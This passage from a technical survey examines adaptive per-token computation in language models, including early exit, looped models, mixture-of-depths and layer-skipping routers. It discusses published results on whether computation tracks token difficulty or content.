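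In one test, the network had to determine whether a list contained an odd or even number of ones. It was wrong almost 40 per cent of the time with a single update per input, but less than 5 per cent of the time with a low enough $\tau$. In the more successful networks, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of digits to check.

Graves also trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The extra updates hardly improved the predictions. The network used more updates at spaces, and more still at commas and full stops. It used no extra updates on random ID numbers, where surprisal and entropy were both high, presumably because more computation doesn't help to guess a random digit. A space almost always follows a full stop, so the extra updates at full stops did little for the immediate prediction. Graves suspects that the network used them to prepare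 for the next clause or sentence. A transformer may behave differently, because it doesn't have to carry everything forward in a single state.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, turned the halting rule into a proper probability distribution. At step $n$ the network computes $\lambda_n$, the probability of stopping now if it has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly step $n$ is then

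$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j).$$

If every $\lambda$ is 0.5, the probabilities of stopping at the first three steps are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Training minimises the expected error over all stopping points, plus a penalty for departing from a geometric distribution that the researchers choose beforehand. In use, the network stops at random according to the stopping probabilities and outputs the prediction from the step where it stops, not an average.

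On the odd-or-even task, a PonderNet settled at about 3 steps although its preset distribution had a mean of 10, so the step count did not simply reproduce the preset. When Banino and colleagues trained a PonderNet on lists with up to 48 digits to check and tested it on lists with 49 to 96, it used about 5 steps and was almost always right. Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance on the longer lists.

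### CALM: compute a layer, check, exit or continue

These networks repeat one update, whereas a standard transformer has different parameters in every layer. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2019) gave each of the six decoder layers of a translation model its own output classifier, so that the model could produce a word after any layer. On German–English translation, it matched a standard model while using less than a quarter of the decoder layers.

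Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, developed this into a method known as CALM. For each new token, the program does the following:

1. It computes the next layer.
2. It computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 from the result.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, it outputs that layer's top prediction. Otherwise it returns to step 1, unless this was the last layer, in which case it outputs the prediction anyway.

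CALM has three versions of the confidence score. The first, the softmax response, is the difference between the two highest next-token probabilities. The second is the cosine similarity between the token's activations before and after the current layer, on the assumption that activations that have stopped changing need no further layers. The third is the output of a small linear classifier trained to predict whether the current top prediction matches the last layer's.

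A threshold for single tokens doesn't control how far the whole text drifts from the full model's text, because one different token can change everything after it. Schuster and colleagues therefore calibrate the threshold on complete outputs. They choose a tolerance $\delta$ for the average dissimilarity between the two texts and try lower and lower thresholds on $n$ sample prompts. In the simplest version, a threshold passes if

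$$e^{-2n\,\max(0,\;\delta-\hat E)^2} \le 0.05,$$

where $\hat E$ is the average dissimilarity on the sample. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, a measured dissimilarity of 0.05 passes, since the left side is 0.007, and 0.07 fails, since it is 0.17. The search ends at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With at least 95 per cent probability, the average dissimilarity on new prompts of the same kind is then within the tolerance. This is a guarantee about average texts and implies nothing about a particular token.

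Schuster and colleagues tested the method on a T5 model, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder of eight layers that writes the output. With a tolerance of 0.25, the average number of decoder layers per token was as follows, with the speedup of the whole model in brackets:

| Task | Softmax response | Similarity of activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 2.62 (2.57×) | 7.97 (1.01×) | 4.51 (2.04×) |
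| English–French translation | 1.76 (2.83×) | 2.84 (1.55×) | 2.97 (2.00×) |
| Questions about a passage | 1.03 (1.88×) | 2.00 (1.68×) | 1.37 (1.11×) |

The summaries thus needed 2.6 layers per token by one measure and nearly all eight by another, with the same tolerance for error. The layer at which a token exits depends on the exit rule as well as the token. The savings also depend on whether one counts arithmetic or time. For summaries, the softmax response roughly doubled the decoder's arithmetic, because it requires a score for every word in the vocabulary at each layer. The model was still faster because those scores can be computed alongside the next layer.

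For summaries and translation, CALM lowers the softmax-response and classifier thresholds as the text grows, because early mistakes spoil more of the text than late ones. Two tokens with identical activations can therefore exit at different layers if they are at different positions. Schuster and colleagues also trained every layer to predict the next token, whereas ordinary training scores only the last layer's predictions, so their model may exit at an earlier layer than the one where an unmodified model settles on its prediction.

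### Two tokens in a 32-layer model

Suppose a 32-layer model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and uses the softmax response. The invented figures below give the top prediction and its lead over the runner-up at two positions.

| Layer | After "keys" | Lead | After "cabinet" | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "of" | 0.10 | "door" | 0.05 |
| 6 | "to" | 0.45 | "is" | 0.15 |
| 9 | "to" | 0.83 | "is" | 0.30 |
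| 20 | "to" | 0.90 | "is" | 0.50 |
| 28 | "to" | 0.92 | "is" | 0.05 |
| 29 | "to" | 0.92 | "are" | 0.20 |
| 32 | "to" | 0.93 | "are" | 0.60 |

The top prediction after "keys" does not change after layer 6, and the one after "cabinet" does not change after layer 29. A perfect rule would exit at those layers and compute 35 layers instead of 64, saving 45 per cent. With a threshold of 0.8, "keys" exits at layer 9 and "cabinet" never exits early, so the model computes 41 layers and saves 36 per cent. With a threshold of 0.4, "keys" exits at layer 6, but "cabinet" exits by layer 20 with the wrong verb.

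A perfect exit rule would stop at the first layer whose prediction matches the last layer's. No real rule can do this, because it would have to know the last layer's prediction in advance, but researchers can simulate it by running all the layers first. Schuster and colleagues did this and found that the first matching layer was on average layer 1.5 of 8 for summaries, 1.3 for translation and 1.2 for questions. Most next-token predictions in these tasks therefore matched the last layer's within the first two layers.

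### Looped models and their extra passes

Looped language models brought back the repeated update by running the same block of layers several times per token, so a model with few parameters can perform as much computation as a deep one. The largest effort is Ouro (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*), which has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and makes up to four passes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smaller version scored 41 per cent after one pass, 60 after two, 67 after three and only slightly more after four.

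Ouro's exit gate computes a stopping probability after each pass, as PonderNet does. The token exits at the first pass where the accumulated probability reaches a threshold. If the stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the accumulated probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so the token exits after two passes with a threshold of 0.5 and after three with a threshold of 0.8. In a final stage of training, the gate learns to continue only where another pass noticeably improves the prediction of the next token. With this gate, Ouro scored about 66 per cent on MMLU using an average of 2.5 passes.

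But the public Ouro models vary their depth much less than this suggests. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all tokens exited after two or three passes, depending on the threshold, and practically none after one. Most tokens exited at the same depth as the token before them. The gate also seems insensitive to disturbance, since *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that adding noise to Ouro models hardly changed the mean exit probability.

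Mishra and colleagues trace the uniform exits to Ouro's training, which penalises each token's distribution over exit passes for departing from an even spread. Their remedy applies the penalty only to the average over all tokens in a batch:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,u)\quad\text{becomes}\quad \mathrm{KL}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\pi_i\,\Big\|\,u\Big),$$

where $\pi_i$ is token $i$'s distribution, $u$ the even one, and KL a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Take four tokens, each certain to exit, one after each of the four passes. The original penalty is 2 bits per token, the highest possible, although the exits are evenly spread overall. The new penalty is zero. In models of 160 million parameters that Mishra and colleagues trained from scratch, the change produced exits at all four depths and frequent large jumps between neighbours. The tokens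 that left early included commas and spaces, though this comes from inspecting a few samples. The lack of variation in the original Ouro is thus weak evidence that tokens need equal depth, because its training discouraged anything else.

In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and gave only about 7 per cent of tokens a second pass through Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They defined a position as hard if a conventionally trained reference model's top prediction there was wrong, and trained a small network to recognise hard positions from the activations after the first pass. The second pass was most often associated with "But" and "So", which can turn an argument in a new direction and are hard to predict.

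The 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests of mathematics, science and programming rose from 47.5 to 51.3. A version that gave every token two passes scored 39.9. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to "latent overthinking". In a two-pass Ouro model they trained for comparison, the second pass corrected 8.7 per cent of next-token predictions but changed 2.1 per cent from right to wrong. Spreading tokens evenly over one, two and three passes scored about 5 points lower on mathematics than giving most tokens one pass.

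When Fu and colleagues switched off the second pass after training, the model still scored 49.6, so more than half of the improvement remained without it. The selective training apparently made the first pass better as well. With the second pass on, the model generated 30 per cent fewer tokens per second than the standard one, although only 6 per cent of tokens went round twice. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, describes a related problem, in which stopping at different depths for different tokens can lower total throughput when a system processes many requests together.

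### The states that later tokens read

All these rules are based on how well the model predicts the next token. But attention at later positions also uses the token's activations. Each head computes two vectors from them, a key for the scoring and a value for the weighted mixture, and systems cache these vectors to avoid recomputing them. If the token "keys" exits at layer 9, the model never computes its activations at layers 10 to 32. When the token "cabinet" reaches layer 20, attention there needs a key and a value for "keys", which the model would normally compute from the activation of "keys" after layer 19.

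The remaining layers may therefore still add information after the prediction has settled. They might add the information that "keys" is the subject of the coming verb, or what kind of keys these are, without changing the prediction of "to". How much is lost by exiting early depends on what replaces the attention keys and values that the skipped layers would have computed.

The most common substitute for a skipped layer's activation is the last computed one. Elbayad and colleagues copied it to all the skipped layers and let each layer compute its own keys and values from the copy. They then made every token exit at a random layer. The translation score was 35.5, against an average of 35.6 when all tokens exited at the same layer, so mixing depths barely lowered the score.

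Schuster and colleagues used the same substitute, and used the simulated perfect rule to isolate its effect. Since every early prediction matched the last layer's, only the copied activations could make the text differ from the full model's. The summaries scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, compared with 38.32 for the full model's. When they copied the finished keys and values instead, the score fell to 23.02. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own matrices for computing keys and values, so those from layer 2 are of little use at layer 7.

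Another variant let later tokens use only the first-layer activations of all earlier output tokens, and it still scored 38.31. This is weak evidence against the objection because a T5 model processes the news article through the whole encoder, and the decoder can use the result at every layer. Only the summary so far, typically about 80 tokens, had shallow states. In a model without a separate encoder, the article would also have shallow states if its tokens exited early.

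Looped models provide a harder test. Ouro's code runs every pass regardless of the exit gate, so it computes all the keys and values and early exit saves nothing. Zhu and colleagues tried to save memory by keeping only one pass's keys and values for generated tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 78.9 with the keys and values from all four passes, 78.9 with only the fourth pass's and 18.7 with only the first's. The first pass's states therefore cannot replace the later ones in a model trained with all four, though some of the drop may come from giving attention an unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. Using only the fourth pass's states is not safe either, since Mishra and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that it reduces performance to zero on many other tests.

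Tokens in the prompt provide a cleaner test. The model's predictions at these tokens are not used, except at the last one, where it predicts the first token of the answer. If running fewer passes over the other prompt tokens makes the answers worse, the cause must be a change in the states that later tokens read. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the passes over these tokens to serve looped models faster. The last prompt token and all generated tokens kept their full number of passes. For every other prompt token, attention read the last keys and values computed.

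The loss in accuracy depended on how many passes over the prompt were removed. For the looped model Huginn, halving them from 32 to 16 nearly doubled throughput and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. A looped version of the OLMo model, running four passes on the answer, scored 37.9 with four passes on the prompt, 36.3 with three and 31.8 with two. The third and fourth passes over the prompt added about six points, although they produced no prediction that the system used. Beyond some depth, further passes evidently added little for later tokens either.

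Du and colleagues also measured how close activations were to their final values. After four of 32 passes on GSM8K, prompt tokens and generated tokens were about equally close. For nine tenths of them, the distance to the final vector was within about 20 per cent of that vector's length. Stopping only the prompt tokens after four passes left accuracy unchanged at 48.3 per cent, while stopping all tokens lowered it to 42.5 per cent. An activation that has nearly stopped changing may therefore still lack something that affects accuracy, which may also be why CALM's similarity score performed poorly.

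Early exit also becomes practical in Ouro when later passes reuse the keys and values from the pass where a token stopped, a method Mishra and colleagues call Ragged KV. Copying keys and values failed in CALM, but a looped model produces them with the same matrices at every pass. With all four passes for the prompt and an average of 3.05 per generated token, Ouro-1.4B scored 62.9 on four reasoning tests, compared with 64.2 with four passes throughout and 60.5 with three. The loss is small partly because neighbouring tokens exit at similar depths, so attention rarely has to combine very different states.

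In the small models whose exits varied more, reusing the keys and values made predictions worse. Mishra and colleagues corrected this by alternating normal training steps with steps in which tokens stopped early and later tokens had to use the keys and values already computed. Predictions at the exit depth then became slightly better than those after all four passes. The exit gate still learned only from each token's own prediction, and two methods that also trained it on the early-stopping steps did no better. An early exit in such a model doesn't show that later tokens needed little from that token, because training may have taught the model to compute what they needed before the token stopped.

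## Mixture-of-depths: letting tokens skip layers

With mixture-of-depths, a token can skip a layer in the middle of the network and rejoin at the next one, whereas a token that exits early skips all the remaining layers. An early-exit rule also decides token by token, so the total saving can't be known in advance. Raposo and colleagues instead fixed how many tokens go through each layer and let the model learn only which ones. Because that number is fixed, some tokens must get less computation than others, whether or not they need less.

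### The router and its quota

In *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2023) had already given each layer a small router that determines whether the layer runs for each token. A training penalty kept the share of tokens that each layer processed close to a target. Raposo and colleagues used a strict limit instead, mainly because hardware runs faster when the size of every calculation is known beforehand.

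Their router multiplies the token's vector $x_i$ by a learned vector $w$ to get a score, $r_i = w^{T}x_i$. The $k$ tokens with the highest scores in the text pass through attention and the feed-forward network, and the rest carry on unchanged:

$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f_i(\tilde X) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ highest},\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde X$ is the set of selected vectors and $f_i$ is the layer's output for token $i$. Multiplying the output by the score lets gradient descent train the router along with the rest of the model.

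Take a text of eight tokens and $k=2$, with these invented scores:

| Token | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are | missing | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Only "keys" and "cabinet" go through the layer. The new vector at "keys" is the old one plus 0.9 times the layer's output. The feed-forward network runs twice instead of eight times, and attention compares 3 pairs of positions instead of 36, because "keys" can attend only to itself and "cabinet" only to "keys" and itself. Those 3 pairs are enough for attention to copy the information that "keys" is plural to "cabinet". If "keys" had skipped the layer, attention could not have copied anything from it to "cabinet" in that layer.

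A good router therefore has to account for later tokens as well as the next prediction. Raposo and colleagues point out that training balances the two because it minimises error over the whole text. This is an advantage over the early-exit tests, which check only whether the next-token prediction has settled.

### Selecting tokens during generation

The top $k$ tokens depend on the whole text, which is available in training but not while the model is generating. After "The keys to", the token "to" has the second-highest score so far. It loses that place only when "cabinet" arrives, after the model has already had to decide whether to run the layer for "to".

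Raposo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first adds a training term that pushes the sigmoid of the score above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for the others, so that the model can compare each score with a fixed threshold. This worsened the language-modelling objective by 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The second trains a small separate network to predict from the token's own vector whether the token will be selected, without affecting the main objective. These predictions soon became 97 to 99 per cent accurate, and using them in place of true top-$k$ selection worsened performance only slightly on 500 million tokens of held-out text.

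So the quota is no longer strict during generation. As with BatchTopK's global threshold, the layer can process every token in a high-scoring run and none in a low-scoring one. But because the threshold comes from training under the quota, the layer still processes about the same share of tokens on ordinary text.

### Training results

In the best setting Raposo and colleagues found, every other layer processed only 256 of a text's 2,048 tokens, or one in eight, and the remaining layers processed all of them. A 220-million-parameter model with this setting slightly outperformed the best standard model trained with the same amount of computation, and each training step was more than 60 per cent faster. Larger mixture-of-depths models did up to 1.5 per cent better than standard models on the training objective, again with equal training computation.

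In a 32-layer model, this setting would send each token through all 16 unrestricted layers and, on average, 2 of the 16 restricted ones. The quota forces each restricted layer to treat tokens unequally, but across the whole network they could be treated equally, by taking turns until each had gone through exactly two restricted layers. In the trained model, some tokens went through every layer and others skipped whenever they could. If each restricted layer picked its tokens at random, a given token would go through all 16 about once in 280 trillion cases, so the model learned to consistently prefer certain tokens.

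Routers that picked tokens at random did drastically worse than both learned routers and standard models. If all tokens benefited equally from a layer, one might expect random selection to work as well as learned selection, so this is fairly good evidence that some tokens benefit more than others. It isn't conclusive, because random selection also makes it unpredictable which earlier tokens a layer can attend to. Sending every eighth token through would be a fairer control.

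### What a fixed quota forces

With $k=2$, two of the eight tokens in the example go through the layer and six skip it, even if the layer would reduce the prediction error by the same amount at all eight, or at none of them. In either case, the selection looks the same as it would if the layer helped two tokens a lot and the other six not at all.

The quota is even easier to see in the looped models of *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025). In the version with up to three passes through a shared block of layers, all tokens make the first pass, two thirds make the second and one third make the third. During training, every text therefore has equal numbers of tokens with one, two and three passes, however difficult the text is.

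Letting tokens skip passes reduces accuracy little, if at all. After training on 20 billion tokens, the three-pass model averaged 41.8 per cent on six benchmarks, against 41.5 for a looped model that gave every token three passes and used 50 per cent more computation. A two-pass version with 167 million parameters scored 43.1 per cent, against 42.3 for a standard model with 315 million parameters and the same training computation. The two-pass model used less computation per token, so it could train on 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. Many tokens evidently gain little from the last pass, but the scores could be the same if every token gained slightly less from each further pass.

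The routers' scores don't measure how much tokens differ either. In one three-pass model, selected tokens scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, with almost nothing in between. The added training term pushes scores apart in this way, so the gap isn't good evidence that there are two distinct kinds of token.

*What Layers When* (Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) introduces GateSkip, which has the opposite problem because its scores hardly differ. GateSkip adds gates to a finished model. Each gate uses the current vector to compute numbers between 0 and 1, then multiplies the output of an attention or feed-forward step by them. A training penalty pushes these numbers towards zero. At inference, GateSkip averages each token's gate values and lets only a fixed share of tokens, say the top 85 per cent, through each layer. In one attention layer, the tokens below the cut-off clustered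 around 0.685 and 0.692, and those above it around 0.702. Moving a gate from 0.69 to 0.70 changes the step's contribution by about 1.5 per cent, but because the share is fixed, that difference can determine whether the token skips the layer.

The order of the scores still contains information. When GateSkip cut computation by 15 per cent in a Llama model with a billion parameters, the model averaged 22.1 per cent on two reasoning tests where it writes out its answer. Skipping tokens at random instead reduced the average to 1.7 per cent.

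Laitenberger and colleagues report up to 15 per cent less computation with more than 90 per cent of baseline accuracy. Their baseline is the model with gates but no skipping, which scored 23.5, and the model with skipping kept 94 per cent of that. The same Llama model without gates scored 31.0, and the model with skipping kept only 71 per cent of that. Most of the loss therefore came from adding and training the gates rather than from skipping. Even without skipping, the gated version of an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored higher than the original on written answers (49.0 against 36.5) but lower on multiple-choice tests (36.7 against 46.3).

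### Thresholds put a price on each layer

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *MoDification* that a fixed $k$ makes tokens skip layers that matter and go through layers that don't. They replace it with a threshold. Each router gives a token a score between 0 and 1, and the layer runs on that token if the score exceeds about 0.5, so any number of tokens can pass.

They converted existing models with about 10 billion tokens of further training. Llama 2 7B scored 45.0 on MMLU before conversion, 36.4 after conversion with the threshold router, and 25.5 with a top-$k$ router, which is about what guessing gives on four-option questions. Part of the gap between the routers may come from the threshold version running more layers. The poor top-$k$ result doesn't contradict Raposo and colleagues, who trained their models with routers from the start.

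Without a quota, something else has to make the model skip layers. When Zhang and colleagues removed the penalty for running layers, their method saved very little computation. With a penalty, the number of layers a token gets depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the token. Suppose again that a layer reduces the error by 0.02 at each of eight tokens. A well-trained router runs the layer for all eight if the penalty is 0.01 per token, and for none if it is 0.03. The advantage over a quota is that tokens that benefit equally from a layer are treated the same.

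FlexiDepth shows how much the price matters. Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, left Llama 3 8B unchanged and added routers with a threshold to the last 16 of its 32 layers. A token that skips a layer goes through a much smaller network instead. Training adds a penalty to the prediction error:

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{\ell} g_t^{\ell}\Big)^2,$$

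where $g_t^\ell$ is the router's score for token $t$ at layer $\ell$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. Because of the square, each further layer costs more than the last. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and scores of 1, a token's fifth optional layer adds 0.009 to its penalty and its fifteenth adds 0.029. This discourages very deep computation even for tokens that would benefit from it, so the measured differences between tokens may understate the real ones.

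Changing the penalty on computation, $\alpha$, can reverse which task gets more of it. With $\alpha = 0.0005$, tokens skipped an average of 3.5 layers on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and 4.0 on questions about a passage, so the mathematics got slightly more computation. With $\alpha = 0.001$, they skipped 10.4 layers on the mathematics and 7.4 on the passage questions, so the mathematics got less. Neither ranking is the true one, because each reflects which computation the model gave up first under a particular penalty.

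Luo and colleagues report that FlexiDepth skips 8 of 32 layers and keeps 100.7 per cent of the original performance. That figure combines results from several routers, because for each benchmark they chose the one that skipped eight layers on it. A single router, with $\alpha = 0.001$, skipped between 2.0 and 10.4 layers depending on the benchmark, 6.25 on average, and kept 102.1 per cent of the original performance. Skipping layers did not make the model faster, because tokens in the same batch take different paths. *vSkipper* (2026) found that FlexiDepth falls into runaway repetition more often than the unmodified model, a problem that benchmark averages can miss. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that running more layers did not consistently make a layer-skipping model safer.

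Tokens that skip a layer in FlexiDepth still compute their attention keys and values there, so later tokens can attend to them. When Luo and colleagues left these out, the score on GSM8K fell from 0.657 to 0.366, so other tokens still need information from a token at the layers it skips. GateSkip copies the keys and values from the layer below. In mixture-of-depths, attention at a layer excludes the tokens that skip it, and in the looped models whose scores Bae and colleagues report above, attention in a pass excludes the tokens that skip that pass. These two designs therefore benefit more from routers that select tokens because later tokens will use them.

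### Experts that do nothing

Mixture-of-experts models, whose routers send each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks (the experts), can vary computation within a layer. The model in *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* does so with zero-computation experts, which return the vector they receive:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N+Z} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad E_i(x)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{FFN}_i(x) & \text{if } i\le N,\\ x & \text{if } i>N.\end{cases}$$

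There are $N$ ordinary experts and $Z$ empty ones, and the weight $g_i$ is zero for every expert that the router did not choose. In a smaller test model, the router chose 12 experts for every token, of which 8 were ordinary on average. A token with 12 ordinary experts used 7.0 billion parameters, and one with 12 empty ones used 4.2 billion. This model reached a lower loss than one that used the same total computation but gave every token exactly 8 ordinary experts. This result is more direct evidence than a router's choices alone that tokens need different amounts of computation. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) uses the same design in a model with 68.5 billion parameters, of which each token uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion.

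Without a constraint, the full LongCat-Flash model would use the empty experts too little, much as Zhang and colleagues' routers rarely skipped when nothing penalized computation. A controller therefore adjusts the routers until tokens get 8 ordinary experts on average, which comes to about 27 billion parameters per token. The constraint applies to the average over a large batch, so one text can use more than another and no individual token has to use an empty expert. The number of ordinary experts varied considerably between tokens, with a standard deviation of about 3. But attention runs for every token, and the token that uses the most parameters uses only 1.7 times as many as the token that uses the fewest.

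### Which tokens receive more computation

The designs do not favour the same tokens:

| Design | More computation | Less computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-depths | Tokens where the next-token entropy is high | Tokens where it is low |
| Mixture-of-Recursions | The first token and content-rich words | Moderately important words |
| GateSkip | The beginning-of-sequence token, punctuation and content words | Prepositions, pronouns and articles |
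| FlexiDepth | Results of calculations, new text | Copied text, predictable word endings |
| LongCat-Flash, first layer | Most other words | Function words, numbers and punctuation |

Raposo and colleagues call the link they found with entropy preliminary. Bae and colleagues interpret their results as showing that more important words get more passes, but they illustrate this with a single passage, in which "and", a dash and a line break got two passes while many ordinary words got one. If importance determined the number of passes, function words such as "and" should have had the fewest.

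Laitenberger and colleagues say in their summary of GateSkip that early layers favour the beginning-of-sequence token and punctuation, while deeper layers favour content words. Their detailed analysis supports only part of this. In their example sentence, every token had a high gate value in the first layer. Function words fell behind in later layers, but the beginning-of-sequence token and punctuation had high values throughout. Across three test sets, the beginning-of-sequence token had the highest average gate value, about 0.01 ahead of the next token, and the tokens after that were less than 0.001 apart.

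The vector at this token is the same in every text, so its high gate value clearly shows that a token can receive a lot of computation without carrying much information. Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that later tokens use this vector as a reference point. If so, the gate value reflects how much the rest of the text depends on the vector.

They also propose using gate values as a safety signal, because "chemical weapon" and "please" had especially high values in one request for instructions to build a chemical weapon. This example is weak support, since "please" is just as common in harmless requests.

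LongCat-Flash treats punctuation in the opposite way to GateSkip, at least in the first layer. Its last layer shows less of a pattern, although in a Chinese passage the tokens just before punctuation marks tended to get fewer experts. The report tentatively suggests that early layers allocate computation by the kind of word, and late layers by how hard the next token is to predict. Across whole benchmarks, English text got more experts than Chinese or mathematics, whereas one would expect mathematics to get more if it were harder.

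FlexiDepth's layer use comes closest to what intuition suggests. The model used an average of 22.0 layers per token to copy a paragraph, 28.7 to summarise it and 30.3 to continue it. It used 20.1 to repeat a list of numbers, 22.5 to add them and 23.9 to multiply them. In the calculations, it used fewer layers for the numbers it copied to the left of an equals sign than for the results on the right. Most tokens in a calculation are copies, which probably explains why multiplication used fewer layers on average than summarising.

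But using many layers doesn't guarantee a correct result. In Luo and colleagues' multiplication example, the results used all 32 layers, and every product after the first is wrong. A token given few layers may also have needed more. When Luo and colleagues replaced their router with a simpler linear one, it gave too few layers to tokens that required calculation, and the GSM8K score fell from 0.657 to 0.131. The language model was the same in both cases, so the number of layers a token gets depends on how well the router recognises the token's needs, as well as on the needs themselves.

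It can also be hard to tell what a router responds to. *LayerRoute* (2026) confirmed that its router's decisions vary substantially with the input, then tested several natural explanations and ruled them out. In mixture-of-depths, the length of a token's vector is worth checking. Doubling the vector doubles its score in the published formula, so a token could be selected simply because its vector is long.

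None of these routers measures how much information a vector contains. A token that skips a layer keeps its whole vector, including everything earlier layers wrote there. It may skip the layer because those earlier layers have already extracted what the model needs, in which case its vector can hold more information about the text than the vector of a token that goes through every layer.

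## Does computation track difficulty or content?

Early exit, looped models and layer skipping suggest an argument that the amount of information a model represents varies from token to token. Its premises are that tokens receive different amounts of computation, that harder tokens receive more, and that tokens are harder when the model has more to represent. The conclusion may be true, but the evidence is weaker for the second premise than for the first, and weakest for the third.

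### When tokens settle

Quotas and penalties can make a router treat tokens differently even if they require equal computation. A model trained without either gives cleaner evidence. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a small looped model on web text, using a random number of passes that averaged eight. Logan then measured how much the next-token probabilities at each token changed from one pass to the next. The probabilities had practically stopped changing by about the sixth pass for half of the tokens. They were still changing for a third of the tokens at the seventh pass, a tenth at the eighth and one in a thousand at the sixteenth. Predictions settled earliest at whitespace and latest at content words.

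However, the number of passes is not a fixed property of a token. An even smaller model, trained with four passes on average, stopped improving after about four. Logan suspects that models learn to finish in roughly the number of passes they were trained with. The order in which tokens settle is therefore more informative than the exact depth, although that order comes from a single training run.

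The evidence for standard transformers is mixed. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the depth of processing does not change with the complexity of the input. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found about the same effective depth for everyday language understanding, school mathematics and competition mathematics.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspect that such comparisons define difficulty too loosely and average over too many tokens. They tested models on short family stories in which the model must combine 2 to 10 stated relations to work out how two people are related. The answer is always one token. They applied the unembedding to the activations at every layer to see at which layer the right answer appeared. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy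 began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. Most smaller models didn't show this difference.

Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When they trained every parameter, the right answer appeared in later layers for harder stories, especially in the larger models, but these models did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they trained only the attention steps, the answer appeared at similar depths for all stories, and the models did just as well on longer stories. Using more depth on harder inputs is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a general method.

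### ANIRA: tasks of known difficulty

It is hard to test whether computation tracks difficulty in ordinary text, because nobody knows the true difficulty of each token. In *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) built a looped model called ANIRA and trained it on artificial tasks whose difficulty they could control. An ordinary layer processes the input, a shared block runs up to 6 times per token (14 for arithmetic), and a last layer produces the prediction. In the early version, a small network sets the number of passes before the looping starts. In the stepwise version, it determines after each pass whether to continue. Once a token stops, its activation is frozen, and later tokens attend to that frozen activation.

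As in Ouro, training penalises each token's distribution over the number of passes $d$ for departing from a preset distribution, here $p(d)\propto b^{-d}$. With $b=2$, the preset distribution makes $d+1$ passes half as likely as $d$, so the penalty discourages extra passes regardless of the token's difficulty.

Both versions still learned to use more passes on harder inputs. The average number of passes at the answer rose with the number of operators in an arithmetic expression, with the size of a graph the model had to search, and with the size of the input to standard algorithms such as sorting. On arithmetic and graph search, the models first used nearly all the available passes and then learned to use fewer without losing accuracy.

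An artificial grammar provided a test within single sequences. As the model generated strings, Moosa and colleagues ran a parser over them and recorded how much work each new token caused. The rank correlations with the model's expected depth were:

| Parser measure | Early version | Stepwise version |
|---|---|---|
| Parse-space expansion | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Parse convergence | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Additions | 0.62 | 0.46 |
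| Multiplications | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Parse-space expansion counts the partial analyses still open at a token, and parse convergence counts the phrases that could end there. Depth's correlations with expansion are substantial, and the penalty may have weakened them, because $b$ was 1 in this experiment, which pushes every token towards an even spread over depths, as in the original Ouro. But a model that predicts well has to keep track of the open analyses, so their number measures both how much there is to represent and how hard the token is. The parser's arithmetic correlates with depth about as strongly. The grammar results therefore support a link between depth and complexity, but they don't show whether depth follows difficulty or content.

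The two versions also seem to rely on different cues. In the graph task, the model had to list everything that a given node depends on. Leaving graph size out of a regression reduced the explained variation by 28 percentage points for the early version and by 5 for the stepwise one. The stepwise version's depth was more closely related to the search's progress, such as how deep the search had gone and how many nodes were waiting. The early version apparently estimates difficulty from how the problem looks, and such an estimate can correlate well with difficulty without following the calculation.

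On the standard algorithms, the models used more passes on inputs larger than those in training but still failed. Accuracy dropped sharply even on input sizes that fell between two sizes used in training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) explains that passes need not match the steps of a task, because one pass updates all positions at once and doesn't generally correspond to one step.

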